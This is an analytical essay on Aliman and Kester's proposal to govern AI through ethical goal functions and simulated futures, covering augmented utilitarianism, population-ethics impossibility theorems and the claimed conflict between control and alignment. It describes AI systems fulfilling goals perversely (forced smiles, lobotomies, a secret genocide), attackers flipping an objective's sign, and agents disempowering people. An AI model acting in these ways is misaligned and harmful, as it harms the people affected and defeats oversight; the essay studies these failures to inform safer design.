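# Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester on AI governance through preemptive simulations

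## What Aliman and Kester proposed in 2019

In 2019, Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester proposed preemptive simulation as a method for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They argued that a society that wants to control such systems must state its ethical aims as a mathematical function that machines can use. Before any machine acts on the function, they proposed, people should experience virtual or augmented reality simulations of the futures it may bring about. The society could then measure how those futures feel and correct its aims.

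In 2019, Aliman was a doctoral candidate in computer science at Utrecht University, and Kester was a senior research scientist at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research. They set out the proposal in *Transformative AI Governance and AI-Empowered Ethical Enhancement Through Preemptive Simulations* (2019), an article in the April issue of *Delphi – Interdisciplinary Review of Emerging Technologies* (volume 2, issue 1, pages 23–29). Much of the detail is in papers that followed that year. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019), which they wrote for a conference in Shenzhen on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), supplies the ethical framework. *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019) supplies formulas and a procedure, and two further conference papers deal with virtual reality. Aliman's doctoral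 thesis, which Utrecht University announced as *Hybrid Cognitive-Affective Strategies for AI Safety*, later extended the work, with autonomous vehicles as its main case.

### Utility functions and how they go wrong

A utility function is a rule that gives each option a number so that a system can choose the option with the highest. Elands, Huizing and colleagues, a TNO group that included Kester, explain the idea in the journal *Militaire Spectator* with a vehicle that has to take a passenger from A to B. Its function combines travel time, passenger comfort, environmental impact and road safety, each with its own weight. As an invented example, suppose a fast route scores 8 for speed and 4 for safety, and a slow route scores 5 and 7. With 70 per cent of the weight on speed and 30 per cent on safety, the fast route wins by 6.8 to 5.6. With those weights reversed, the slow route wins by 6.4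 to 5.2. Changing the weights changes which route the car takes, but not how well it drives. An ethical goal function is a utility function of this kind that a society or its representatives write to tell an AI system what to aim for.

A machine may achieve a goal as literally stated but in a way that the people who set it would abhor, a failure known as perverse instantiation. Aliman and Kester collect four standard examples. In two from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine with the goal "make us smile" paralyses human faces into permanent smiles, and one with the goal "make us happy" puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of people's brains. In the other two, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a machine that has to make all people happy either lobotomises everyone or kills everyone so that no one is left to be unhappy.

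The problem is partly the wording of the goals. Smiles and pleasure are poor measures of what people want, and psychology has better ones. Aliman and Kester use the example of PERMA, a measure of well-being with five elements: positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. A person with a paralysed face gains none of these. A person with an electrode in the brain may have the positive emotions but hardly the relationships or achievement, and much the same is true of a person given a lobotomy. So a goal of raising this broader kind of well-being ("make all people flourish") rules out three of the four examples.

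Aliman and Kester add their own example, in which a machine told to make all people flourish carries out a secret genocide until only a few people remain in later generations, all of them uninformed and flourishing. Every survivor can score highly on all five elements of flourishing. They have friends and meaningful work, and because they know nothing of the killing, they do not grieve. Psychologists could refine the measure further without blocking the killing, because it scores only the survivors.

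Aliman and Kester trace this second kind of failure to the perspective from which people write the goal. The writers score a future population as remote observers would, but when they see the result, they respond as participants and call it perverse. They left their own revulsion, a fact about people alive now, out of the function. Aliman and Kester call this the perspectival fallacy of utility assignment. They propose letting the value of a scenario depend on the mental states of the people who evaluate it. The secret genocide then scores badly from the start because the people who contemplate it are appalled, even though the survivors will never find out.

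A simpler fix would also handle this case. A goal that added up the well-being of everyone alive today, and counted each death as a loss, would rate the genocide as a catastrophe without taking anyone's revulsion into account. The example is therefore evidence against goals that consider only the people left at the end, but it does not show by itself that a goal must include the feelings of the people who write it. Aliman and Kester also draw on population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares populations of different sizes, to argue against simple totals.

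### Augmented utilitarianism

The framework they built on this diagnosis is called augmented utilitarianism. The name is misleading because utilitarianism holds that people ought to produce the most happiness, while augmented utilitarianism is descriptive. It describes what a society should want an agent, human or artificial, to do, given the society's own aims and its wish to achieve them as fully as possible. It does not address whether those aims are right. In *Moral programming*, a later chapter on the framework, Aliman and Kester (2022) warn readers not to confuse it with utilitarianism and compare it to a blank scaffold that users fill with values from whatever ethical tradition they choose.

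Augmented utilitarianism keeps the utilitarian idea of maximising a number but changes what the number is assigned to. In the 2019 version, society chooses the aim, for which Aliman and Kester suggest well-being, and scientists supply a way to measure it. Suppose a driverless car mounts the pavement to avoid a lorry and injures a pedestrian. In virtue ethics, the judgement depends on the agent and its character. In duty-based ethics, it depends on the action, and driving on the pavement breaks a rule. In classical utilitarianism, it depends on the outcome, with the injury weighed against the harm the lorry would have caused. In augmented utilitarianism, it depends on the whole event, from the starting situation through the action to the result, and on a fourth element, the perceiver (called the "experiencer" in the 2019 comparison). This is the person judging the event, whose state of mind,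 memories and culture affect the verdict.

Aliman and Kester give empirical reasons for including all four. They rely on dyadic morality, a psychological theory by Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray, which holds that people condemn an act more strongly the more they see it as an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim. That perception involves the agent, the act and the victim, and it varies from person to person. In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester also cite research in which people considered crashes of self-driving cars more severe than similar crashes with human drivers, regardless of the cause. A function that scores only outcomes cannot reproduce this difference, because the outcomes are alike.

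Whether the framework should reproduce this difference is a separate question. People may judge self-driving cars more harshly because of a considered view about machines and responsibility, or just because the cars are unfamiliar, and a descriptive framework has no standard of its own for telling which. Aliman and Kester are aware that people's judgments are biased, and they list "debiasing" as one of the framework's components. They are particularly concerned that people are bad at predicting how they will feel about a future event, a problem that simulated experience is meant to address.

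### The precedent and the four claims

Kester's earlier work already included the idea of trying out a policy in simulation. In *Telling autonomous systems what to do*, Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx (2018) argue that nobody can write a procedure for every failure and situation an autonomous machine may meet, because there are too many combinations of states and actions. Machines will therefore have to assess and manage themselves, and they will need some understanding of the people they work with. Humans will supply goal functions, which include rules, norms and moral values and assign a utility to every possible outcome of the machine's actions.

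Aliman and Kester credit this paper with an approach they call policy-by-simulation, and in *Requisite Variety* they suggest that a society may need to use this approach before deploying advanced AI with ethical goal functions. Others at TNO also used the phrase. In August 2018 TNO, where Peter Werkhoven was science director, and the University of Amsterdam agreed on a partnership called "Policy by Simulation" to predict the effects of policy measures with computational models, in fields such as health, crime and the energy transition. Such models forecast, for instance, congestion or hospital admissions, whereas Aliman and Kester wanted to have a person experience the simulated situation and to record what that was like.

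In the *Delphi* article Aliman and Kester make four claims, in this order:

1. To govern AI effectively, humans have to specify their ethical conceptions quantitatively, within a "consequential framework".
2. Advanced AI forces society to provide goal functions that machines can understand, and in doing so opens a socio-technological feedback loop, a repeated cycle of writing goals, observing or simulating the results and revising the goals, which can improve the ethics of the society as a whole.
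3. Impossibility theorems, which are proofs that no ranking of possible populations can meet certain plausible ethical conditions all at once, are sound, but they do not show that such a framework is unfeasible.
4. AI, with other science and technology, can give people a simulated first-person experience of future states of the world, and with it an estimate of what the authors term artificially simulated future instant utility: how pleasant or unpleasant the simulated event is, moment by moment, for the person going through it.

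These claims differ in strength. The first is that humans *have to* quantify, while the claim about the feedback loop is only that it could improve a society's ethics. The claim about the theorems is defensive, and its failure would undermine the whole proposal, because a goal function that contradicts the firmest convictions of the people who wrote it is useless for governing. The simulations could be useful even to a society that declined to write its values as a function, since a legislature might also use them to test an ordinary law.

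The "consequential framework" of the *Delphi* article is also somewhat at odds with *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, where Aliman and Kester fault consequentialist theories for leaving out context. The two are compatible if "consequential" describes the machine's method, which is still to choose whatever scores highest, and the criticism applies to what the score covers.

### Once round the loop

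A city about to admit driverless cars could use the procedure in *Requisite Variety* to decide what the cars should aim for. The city would first agree on how it will later judge success, for example by the trend in residents' satisfaction with the cars. It would then agree on a list of measurable factors that may count, such as travel time, comfort, environmental impact and safety, the four in the TNO example. Residents need not agree on how much each factor matters. Each resident assigns weights, or a panel of experts and legislators does so on their behalf, and the city combines the weights into one goal function.

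The preemptive simulation comes next. A group of residents experiences selected events that the function would permit, as a film, an immersive audio story or a scene in virtual reality. One resident is a passenger who arrives late because the car kept giving way, and another stands at the kerb with a child while a car passes close by at the permitted speed. Researchers record how pleasant or unpleasant each moment is. If the scene at the kerb is much worse than people expected when they chose their weights, the city can move weight from travel time to safety before any cars are on the road.

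The cars then go into service. *Moral programming* divides responsibility for them: the legislature sets the legal limits, the organisation that runs the cars supplies the values within those limits, the manufacturer tests the vehicles before and during use, and the courts decide who is accountable when something goes wrong. Auditors and judges can examine the cars' counterfactual explanations, which describe what the cars would have done if circumstances had been different. After a set period, the city checks the measure of success it fixed at the start, changes the goals where needed and repeats the process. Aliman and Kester compare these regular updates to democratic elections. The updates are needed because, in their framework, the value of an event depends on the perceiver's state of mind, so it changes when people change.

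All this assumes that the city can change a car's goals without affecting its ability to drive. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, make that separation a condition of the approach, with developers responsible for the driving and regulators overseeing the ethics. They object to cars that learn to drive end to end from sensor data because such cars have no explicit goal function to inspect or change.

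It is harder to say what would justify the city in claiming that its ethics had improved after a few turns of the loop. Rising satisfaction is evidence of improvement only if satisfaction was the right thing to track, and Aliman and Kester allow the loop to change the final goal as well as the weights. A society that changes its goal along the way can say that it prefers its present values to its former ones, but most societies would say that whether or not their values had improved. "Enhancement" needs a standard from outside the loop, and a framework that does not prescribe what people ought to do is poorly placed to provide one. The more modest claim that a city will catch some mistakes earlier if it rehearses its choices and publishes them avoids this problem.

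Gros, Kester and colleagues have since carried out one stage of the circuit with real people. For *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (2025), they recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, most of them students, and gave each of them 24 dilemmas. Each dilemma offered two actions by an automated vehicle, and participants could choose either or neither. The options varied in six respects: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the situation, the victim's age, the legality of the car's action and environmental harm. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight the group gave to each factor, and the resulting goal function predicted 63.8 per cent of choices correctly. Participants strongly preferred to pick one of the two actions, so guessing would be right closer to half the time than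 a third. The function therefore captures some of the group's preferences but misses a lot. Participants also read descriptions of the dilemmas rather than experiencing them first-hand, and the feedback loop around the function is still a proposal.

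## Should a society write its values as a mathematical function?

In the *Delphi* article, Aliman and Kester argue that humans have to express their ethical conceptions as quantities if they want to govern AI. The best argument for this is about accountability. A machine that chooses between options trades some goods off against others, whether or not anyone has written the trade-offs down. Elands and colleagues point out that in traditional systems the objectives are often implicit in the problem-solving code. In that case, the manufacturer's programmers have in effect set the objectives, which are difficult to change after delivery. If the legislature writes the objectives as a separate function, campaign groups, allied governments and courts can read it, voters can object to it, and a later legislature can change it.

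Elands and colleagues have military systems in mind. At present, a commander may have to interpret rules of engagement within minutes and answer for the result in court. With a goal function, the legislature makes the hard trade-offs beforehand, when it has time to think. The machine explains its chosen course of action, and the commander can approve or veto it. A commander who overrides a plan that follows from the function may have to justify this to the judicial authorities. The arrangement takes some moral pressure off commanders but also gives them a reason to defer to the machine when they have doubts.

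Rules are easier to read than functions, and it is usually obvious when someone has broken one. But a machine that runs on rules needs one for every situation, and it needs a way to decide between rules that conflict. Ranking priorities does not help much. A car that always put safety before speed would never drive anywhere. To be useful, it has to accept a little risk to save a lot of time, and it needs numbers to weigh one against the other. A machine can learn these numbers, so the public does not have to write them.

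### The requisite variety argument

In *Requisite Variety*, Aliman and Kester justify writing the function, and making it complicated, with two results from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. According to Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem, anything that controls a system well has to work as a model of it. According to Ashby's law of requisite variety, a controller needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it may face. A thermostat connected only to a heater, for example, can't cool a room in a heatwave. An ethical goal function is supposed to keep a machine within the limits of what people find acceptable, so it has to model their moral judgements, including how those judgements vary.

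Aliman and Kester treat an incomplete function as a security problem. An attacker who knows human moral intuitions well could look for events where the function's scores don't match people's judgments. If the function counts only injuries, the attacker can pair an accidental injury with a deliberate one, which people judge very differently but the function scores the same. Every morally relevant factor left out of the function is another weakness to exploit. Aliman and Kester conclude that the function has to cover the whole event and the perceiver, including the perceiver's feelings, since according to the neuroscience they cite, no human decision is free of feeling.

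The argument shows that a function will sometimes get things wrong if it ignores a difference people care about. It does not establish how much variety is enough, and it is an odd argument for writing the function by hand. Aliman and Kester want to use existing findings about moral judgement from neuroscience and psychology instead of learning a model from human intuitions. But a large learned model can represent far more variety than any list of factors. The function that Gros and colleagues estimated for automated vehicles has six attributes with four levels each, so it can distinguish at most 4,096 kinds of outcome.

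*Requisite Variety* also suggests reducing the variety of human judgements. If AI systems helped everyone to a high level of well-being, people's experiences and surroundings would become more alike, and their moral views might converge. This is speculative, and prosperous, contented people still disagree about abortion and animal rights. A society also might not want a tool of government that works better the more its citizens think alike.

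### From one person's judgement to a formula

Classical utilitarianism assigns a value U(s′), where s′ is the state of the world after an action. Aliman and Kester replace it with Uₓ(s, a, s′), which also depends on the situation beforehand (s), the action (a) and the perceiver (x). In the earlier example of the car on the pavement, s is the car with a lorry coming towards it, a is the swerve, s′ is the injured pedestrian and the unhurt passenger, and x is a resident who judges the event. Two residents can give the same event different numbers, and one resident can give different numbers to two events that end in the same injury.

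The number comes from the perceiver's state of mind:

Uₓ(s, a, s′) = vₓ(mₓ((s, a, s′), Bₓ, Pₓ, Eₓ))

The function mₓ gives the mental state that the event produces in x, which also depends on signals from inside the body (Bₓ), past experience (Pₓ) and what x senses of the surroundings (Eₓ). The function vₓ turns that state into a number. Aliman and Kester say only that vₓ should have a scientific basis, so the formula shows what a moral judgement depends on but cannot be used to calculate one. All of these things also change over time, so strictly the function should include the time t, but Aliman and Kester leave it out for simplicity and rely on regular updates.

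Nobody could ask every person to score every possible event, and Aliman and Kester say plainly that this version would not scale. Their practical substitute has the four steps that the city with the driverless cars followed above: agree on a measure of success, agree on the factors, collect each person's preferences and add them up. The sum is

U_total(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wₙᵢ · fₙᵢ(Cᵢ)

Each Cᵢ is a cluster of related measurements, such as indicators of road safety. The preference function fₙᵢ describes how person n values changes in that cluster. It is a straight line if every improvement matters equally, and a curve that flattens if the first improvements matter most. The weight wₙᵢ is the importance person n gives to the cluster, and each person's weights add up to 1. The inner sum gives one person's score for an option, and the outer sum adds up the scores of all N people. Laws can enter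 as constraints that rule out some actions.

Suppose Anna and Ben have to choose between two driving policies, and each judges a policy by a weighted sum of its safety and speed scores. Policy P scores 0.9 on safety and 0.4 on speed, while policy Q scores 0.6 on safety and 0.9 on speed. Anna gives safety a weight of 0.7 and speed a weight of 0.3, and Ben does the reverse.

| | Policy P | Policy Q |
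|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75 | 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69 |
| Ben | 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55 | 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Total | 1.30 | 1.50 |

Anna prefers P and Ben prefers Q, so a simple vote would tie. The formula selects Q because Ben's preference is stronger (0.26 against Anna's 0.06). That is reasonable only if a hundredth of a point means the same for both. The formula therefore depends on comparing the strength of different people's preferences, and economists and philosophers have long disputed whether this is possible.

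The result also depends on how the city sets the scales. If it measured speed against a slower benchmark, P might score 0.7 for speed while Q still scored 0.9. With the same weights, P would then win by 1.60 to 1.50, although neither Anna nor Ben had changed their mind. They could adjust their weights to suit the new scale, but only if they understood how it had changed.

Aliman and Kester compare the procedure to voting, in which each person divides a vote among the clusters. Like other voting systems, it gives people a reason to exaggerate. If Anna claims to care only about safety, P scores 1.45 and Q scores 1.41, so the option she prefers wins. Ben can respond by claiming to care only about speed, which puts Q ahead again. If everyone does this, the weights no longer reflect what people value.

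People can weight the factors differently, but they must agree on which factors to include, how to add them up and how to measure success, so much of the moral argument moves to those choices. Each factor has to be scientifically measurable, which favours travel time over, say, the dignity of pedestrians. Letting a panel of experts set the weights is more practical than polling everyone, but it replaces the vote with the experts' guess about public values.

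The function by Gros and colleagues illustrates both the weaknesses and the appeal of the approach. The researchers took five of its six attributes from their own earlier studies and added the sixth, environmental harm, because participants had suggested it. They fitted one set of weights to everyone's choices instead of adding up personal functions, so the result doesn't show who disagreed with whom. If only one option involves death or serious injury, a fixed rule picks the option with less physical harm before any weighing. The researchers based this rule on a pilot study. The main experiment never asked participants to choose between a serious injury and a minor one, so it did not test this rule, which is the most consequential part of the function.

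However, readers can find all this out because the rule and the weights are published. For example, in dilemmas involving death or serious injury, a minor traffic offence such as briefly entering a bus lane lowers an option's score by 1.71, while a moderate one such as speeding in a residential area lowers it by only 1.24. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but a regulator would want to ask about it before any car used the function. Few people could find a similar oddity in a neural network.

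It is less clear what such weights measure. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes an AI that follows people's revealed preferences from one that follows their ideal preferences, their interests or their values. Gros and colleagues estimated revealed preferences from students' choices in a questionnaire. Aliman and Kester want the function to capture what a society should want given its own goals, and in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* they warn that observed choices can be a poor guide to what people find good when they experience it. *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, 2026) adds that moral priorities shift from one situation to another. The 2025 function allows for this by using separate weights for severe and mild cases, but other situations may need their own.

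### Separating the goals from the machine

*Moral programming* divides responsibility among the legislature, operator, manufacturer and courts, which works only if the goals are a separate part of the machine. Otherwise a court cannot tell whether a car hit someone because it had the wrong priorities or because it drove badly. Aliman, Kester and colleagues named this separation in *Orthogonality-based disentanglement of responsibilities for ethical intelligent systems*. It resembles Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom's thesis is about all possible agents, but Aliman and Kester explain in *Moral programming* that they need only one kind of architecture in which engineers can change the goals without changing the abilities. An example is a planner that simulates the results of its options and scores each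 with a utility function.

If officials can easily replace a system's goal, so can an attacker. In *Error-Correction for AI Safety*, Aliman, Elands and colleagues (2020) note that someone who wants a harmful system sometimes only has to reverse the sign of its objective, so that it seeks what it should avoid. Elands and colleagues suggest protecting the function with blockchain technology and insist that the machine must never be able to change the function.

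People may also notice a problem with a goal too late to correct it. *Moral programming* takes an example from Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, of an automated bottle factory told to maximise production. Its owner can read and revise this goal, but the factory makes so many unsaleable bottles that he goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. Aliman and Kester suggest giving machines real-time information about people, such as signs of bodily arousal and ratings of how pleasant they find a situation. They acknowledge that this would be costly and would risk people's privacy.

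### Learned values and written principles

Developers of large language models have mostly used another method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. The case for this method is strong, because people can often recognise a cruel or dishonest answer without being able to say what makes it so. They do not have to agree on a list of measurable factors first. Their reactions to many thousands of examples can also convey distinctions that a committee would not think to write down, which is an advantage by the standard of requisite variety.

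Systems that learn values from feedback still depend on a numerical reward. Cano (2026), in *On Bilateral Contractualism as a Condition for Alignment*, observes that this reward reduces complicated standards to a single number and leaves much of the system's internal objective undetermined. The feedback is also noisy, and it teaches models to agree with what users already believe. A model trained this way therefore has something like a utility function that nobody can read and that partly rewards flattery.

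Written principles are an attempt to make the values readable again. On 21 January 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a new version of *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. It is 84 pages long and is addressed mainly to Claude, as Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the text to produce training material for later versions of itself, including conversations in which the constitution might be relevant and rankings of possible answers.

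Anthropic's constitution for Claude mostly gives reasons for the behavior it asks for. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models "need to understand why we want them to behave in certain ways", because they have to apply broad principles in unforeseen situations. The constitution also sets a few absolute limits, such as the ban on helping with biological weapons that Azar (2026) mentions in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*.

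Such a document has many of the advantages that Elands and colleagues claim for a goal function. Anyone can read and criticise the constitution, and anyone can reuse it because Anthropic gave up its copyright. The company can revise it, and it is clear who is responsible for the text. But readers cannot work out from the text how Claude will behave, because training may not produce what the text describes. A planner, by contrast, maximises the written function itself. Even then, the function only partly guarantees how the machine will behave, because the car still has to estimate from its cameras how badly someone would be hurt, and it may get that wrong.

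Neither format determines who chooses the values. The constitution sets out Anthropic's own intentions, and although external reviewers contributed to it, no legislature set its limits. Connected Automated Driving's *How to deliver safe, ethical, equitable road use with automated vehicles* describes a method Reed Mobility developed for developers and regulators to ask the public what it expects of automated vehicles and adjust the goal functions accordingly. Regulators could consult the public about a prose document in the same way.

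In practice, these approaches all limit what can be traded off. Elands and colleagues would hard-code certain rules as a "red line" around the goal function, Gros and colleagues put a rule about physical harm before the weighted sum, and Anthropic adds absolute limits to a document that otherwise relies on judgement. The approaches differ in how they handle trade-offs within those limits. A driverless car repeatedly makes the same few kinds of trade-off, so publishing a set of weights is feasible and informative. An assistant that answers questions about divorce, chemotherapy and tax has no comparably short list of factors to weigh, so a society would do better to write principles for it.

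### Fallible models and the AI safety paradox

Aliman and Kester have partly moved away from the claim that humans must quantify their values. *Moral programming* treats utility functions as one format among several, including rules and knowledge graphs (networks of linked concepts), and describes every such model as a heuristic that may be wrong. Aliman and Kester follow the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that all knowledge is fallible, so a society can never prove that it has chosen the right values. In their view, it needs only a reasonable starting point and a way to make corrections. They want the machine to ask a person when the stakes are high and people are unsure of their values.

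They also concede that a formula can only choose among options someone has already thought of, while people facing a moral problem often invent new ones. A resident asked to choose between a fast, risky route past a school and a slow, safe one may propose closing the street to cars when lessons end, an option that no weighting of speed and safety would produce.

One premise of the 2022 chapter is outdated. Aliman and Kester wrote that human morality exists in natural language, which machines can neither read nor understand, so someone had to translate it into a formal model. Language models can now read about morality, though whether they understand it is open to dispute, and developers use ordinary prose to shape what the models do. A general-purpose assistant may therefore not need the translation, although a planner in a car still does.

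Their most ambitious later claim is the "AI safety paradox", which Aliman, Elands and colleagues set out in *Error-Correction for AI Safety*. The paper divides all systems into two types. Type II systems, such as humans, can act independently, intentionally and consciously, and can consider what might happen, what might have happened and what they could have done. All other systems, including every AI that existed in 2020, are Type I. People can control a Type I system, but it does not understand enough to share their values. A Type II system could come to share human values and even help to develop new ones, but nobody can predict or control it, because what it does will depend on knowledge it has not yet created. Control and value alignment are therefore "conjugate requirements", and *Moral programming* states that no single system can meet both.

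In 2019, Aliman and Kester proposed the goal function as a method of value alignment. In their later view, it can only be used to control a machine, and the machine will never share the values the function encodes.

Current language models do not fit the two types well. They readily answer questions about what might have happened and what they could have done differently, which is most of the working definition of Type II, but nobody knows how to test whether they are conscious. Aliman and colleagues assumed that a system able to reason about itself in this way would also be conscious. If they were right, today's models might already be conscious. If not, the definition combines two properties that can occur separately, and the paradox leaves unclear which one makes a system uncontrollable.

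The argument also moves too quickly from being unable to predict a system to being unable to control it. An employer cannot predict what an engineer will discover but can still decide which doors the engineer's pass opens. *Claude's Constitution* similarly tries to set limits that a model's own judgement may not override, while also explaining values to the model. Neither the limits nor the explanations work perfectly, but if both work to some degree in the same model, the strict version of the paradox is false, though a tension remains and grows as systems become better at getting round their limits. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) finds a similar tension in the aims of AI researchers, who have never settled whether they are building tools for human goals or independent beings with goals of their own.

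That tension is a reason to want both good values and control, since each matters most when the other fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe the general strategy as defence in depth, in which developers use several techniques at once because every technique can fail. It works only if the techniques do not all fail together. A model that learned its limits in the same training as its values could lose both at once, but a separate program that checks the model's actions against a written rule would still be in place.

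## Do impossibility theorems defeat an ethical goal function?

A future-oriented goal function has to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. This requires what Greaves describes in *Population axiology*, a theory of when one state of affairs is better than another, where the two may differ in how many people ever live and who they are. The obvious approach is to add up everyone's welfare, counting a life that contains nothing good or bad as zero.

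Suppose population A has 10 billion people at a welfare of 90, a total of 900 billion. Population Z has 10,000 billion people at a welfare of 1, a total of 10,000 billion. Ranking by total welfare puts Z far above A, although each life in Z is barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Ranking by average welfare puts A first, but it also has an absurd result. In a world where everyone is in torment, adding people in slightly milder torment counts as an improvement because it raises the average.

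### What Arrhenius proved

Several economists and philosophers looked for a compromise. Yew-Kwang Ng multiplied average welfare by a factor that grows more and more slowly as the population grows. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, Arrhenius (2000) applies Ng's formula to a population of one person with a welfare of 100. On one setting of the formula, adding two people at +1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94. The formula therefore ranks creating one life that is worse than nothing above creating two that are worth living, which Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion.

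Another compromise subtracts a fixed "critical level" from each person's welfare before summing. If the level is 10, ten extra people at 5 count as −50 and one extra person at −5 counts as −15, so adding the one person ranks higher, which is the Sadistic Conclusion again.

Arrhenius proved that such failures are unavoidable. No complete ranking of populations that depends only on people's welfare can meet all six of these conditions:

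- **Dominance:** If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the first is better.
- **Addition:** If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing population, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
- **Minimal non-extreme priority:** For some number n, adding n very happy people and one person whose life is slightly worse than nothing is at least as good as adding n + 1 people whose lives are barely worth living.
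- **No Repugnant Conclusion:** Some population of equally and very happy people is at least as good as any population of barely worthwhile lives.
- **No Sadistic Conclusion:** It is never better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare.
- **No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion:** A perfectly equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

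The proof is long, but Arrhenius has a shorter theorem with slightly different conditions, which Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, reproduces. It can be illustrated with population A. Assume that A is at least as good as any population of barely worthwhile lives, then change it in three steps:

1. Raise the 10 billion people from 90 to 91 and add 10,000 billion people at 1. The original people gain and the newcomers have lives worth living, so this is no worse than A.
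2. Give all 10,010 billion people a welfare of 2. The total nearly doubles and the inequality disappears, so this is no worse than step 1. (Anyone who disagrees can add more people in step 1, since the condition requires only that some number is large enough.)
3. Raise everyone to 3. This is better than step 2.

The final population must therefore be better than A. But a life at 3 is still barely worth living, so by assumption A is at least as good as the final population. Each judgement is plausible, but together they rank the populations in a circle.

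Some philosophers escape the impossibility theorems by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) makes this harder with a theorem whose conditions rule out a worse conclusion, that enough barely worthwhile lives can make up for any number of terrible ones. Philosophers are still looking for a way around the theorems, for instance in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025). Greaves concludes that choosing a theory seems to mean choosing which intuition to give up.

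### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

Peter Eckersley, then at the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that this is a practical problem for engineers. He was concerned about systems that ration medical care, advise on prison sentences or select military targets, rather than driverless cars choosing whom to hit, which he thought had received too much attention. Such systems have to trade off some people's lives and welfare against others', and a system that does so with a definite utility function will violate some strong moral intuition.

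Eckersley considers several ways to avoid the impossibility theorems. Learning the function from human feedback does not help, because people's choices will reflect the same conflicting principles. Blending theories does not help either. A weighting of total against average welfare may look sensible for today's population, but the total would far outweigh the average if technology allowed a far larger population. A society could decide which principle to abandon, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that decision into a machine while people disagree so much about it.

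His own proposal is to make the objective uncertain. One version is a partial order, in which the system can judge that one outcome is better than another, that the two are equal, or that it cannot compare them. At least two comparisons in the circle have to stay open, because if only one did, the other three would settle it.

The other version assigns a probability that one outcome is better than another. Any complete ranking must break at least one of the four links in the circle, so the links' probabilities of being broken add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one link must have a probability of 25 per cent or more. For a circle of n links, that threshold is 1/n. A system could then act when one option is clearly the most likely to be best and otherwise ask for supervision.

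Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with open-ended objectives that contain no uncertainty will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will mostly leave others alone.

Philosophers disagree about whether incomplete rankings escape the theorems. Arrhenius accepts that the 2000 proof needs a complete ranking, but asks why someone who cares only about welfare, and can compare it between people, should be unable to compare a very happy population with a barely happy one. *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (Arrhenius 1999) also proves a version that assumes less about the ranking. Thomas (2016), however, in *Topics in Population Ethics*, considers vagueness about value a promising way to escape the theorems or at least soften them.

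### Aliman and Kester's reply

In the *Delphi* article, Aliman and Kester thank Eckersley for a discussion of utility functions and impossibility theorems. They accept the proofs, and in *Requisite Variety* they agree with him that a function affected by the theorems is a safety risk, but they deny that every utility function is affected.

Aliman and Kester treat the Repugnant Conclusion as another case of the perspectival fallacy of utility assignment, like the secret genocide. A total utilitarian scores populations A and Z only by the welfare of the people who would live in them, and leaves out the reaction that makes people today call the result "repugnant". Aliman and Kester argue that in practice people judge a policy that leads from their own situation to another one, rather than ranking populations in the abstract.

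In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, Aliman and Kester support this with a reversed case. People who already live in Z₀, a population about as large and as badly off as Z, may find it repugnant to prefer a policy that leads to A, because almost everyone might have to die out or be killed on the way. The ranking of the two populations therefore reverses when the starting point changes. Aliman and Kester conclude that theorems like Arrhenius's do not apply to a function that takes the raters' mental states into account.

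The reversed case is good evidence that the route matters, but weaker evidence against ranking the destinations, because it changes both the route and the destination at once. If the people of Z₀ chose to have fewer children over a thousand years, and each generation was better off than the last, many of them might welcome the move to A.

### Running the circle again

A check that comes from neither side of the dispute is to test the circle with the perceiver and the starting point fixed. Suppose Anna lives in A and considers four policies. One keeps A as it is, and the others lead to the populations in steps 1, 2 and 3. Augmented utilitarianism gives each policy a number that represents Anna's judgement of the whole transition. If she rates step 1 no lower than A, step 2 no lower than step 1, and step 3 higher than step 2, the function has to put step 3 above A, because numbers cannot be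 ranked in a circle. If she also judges that A is at least as good as step 3, the function misrepresents at least one of her judgements. The same conflict arises for the social sum, which also gives each option a single number.

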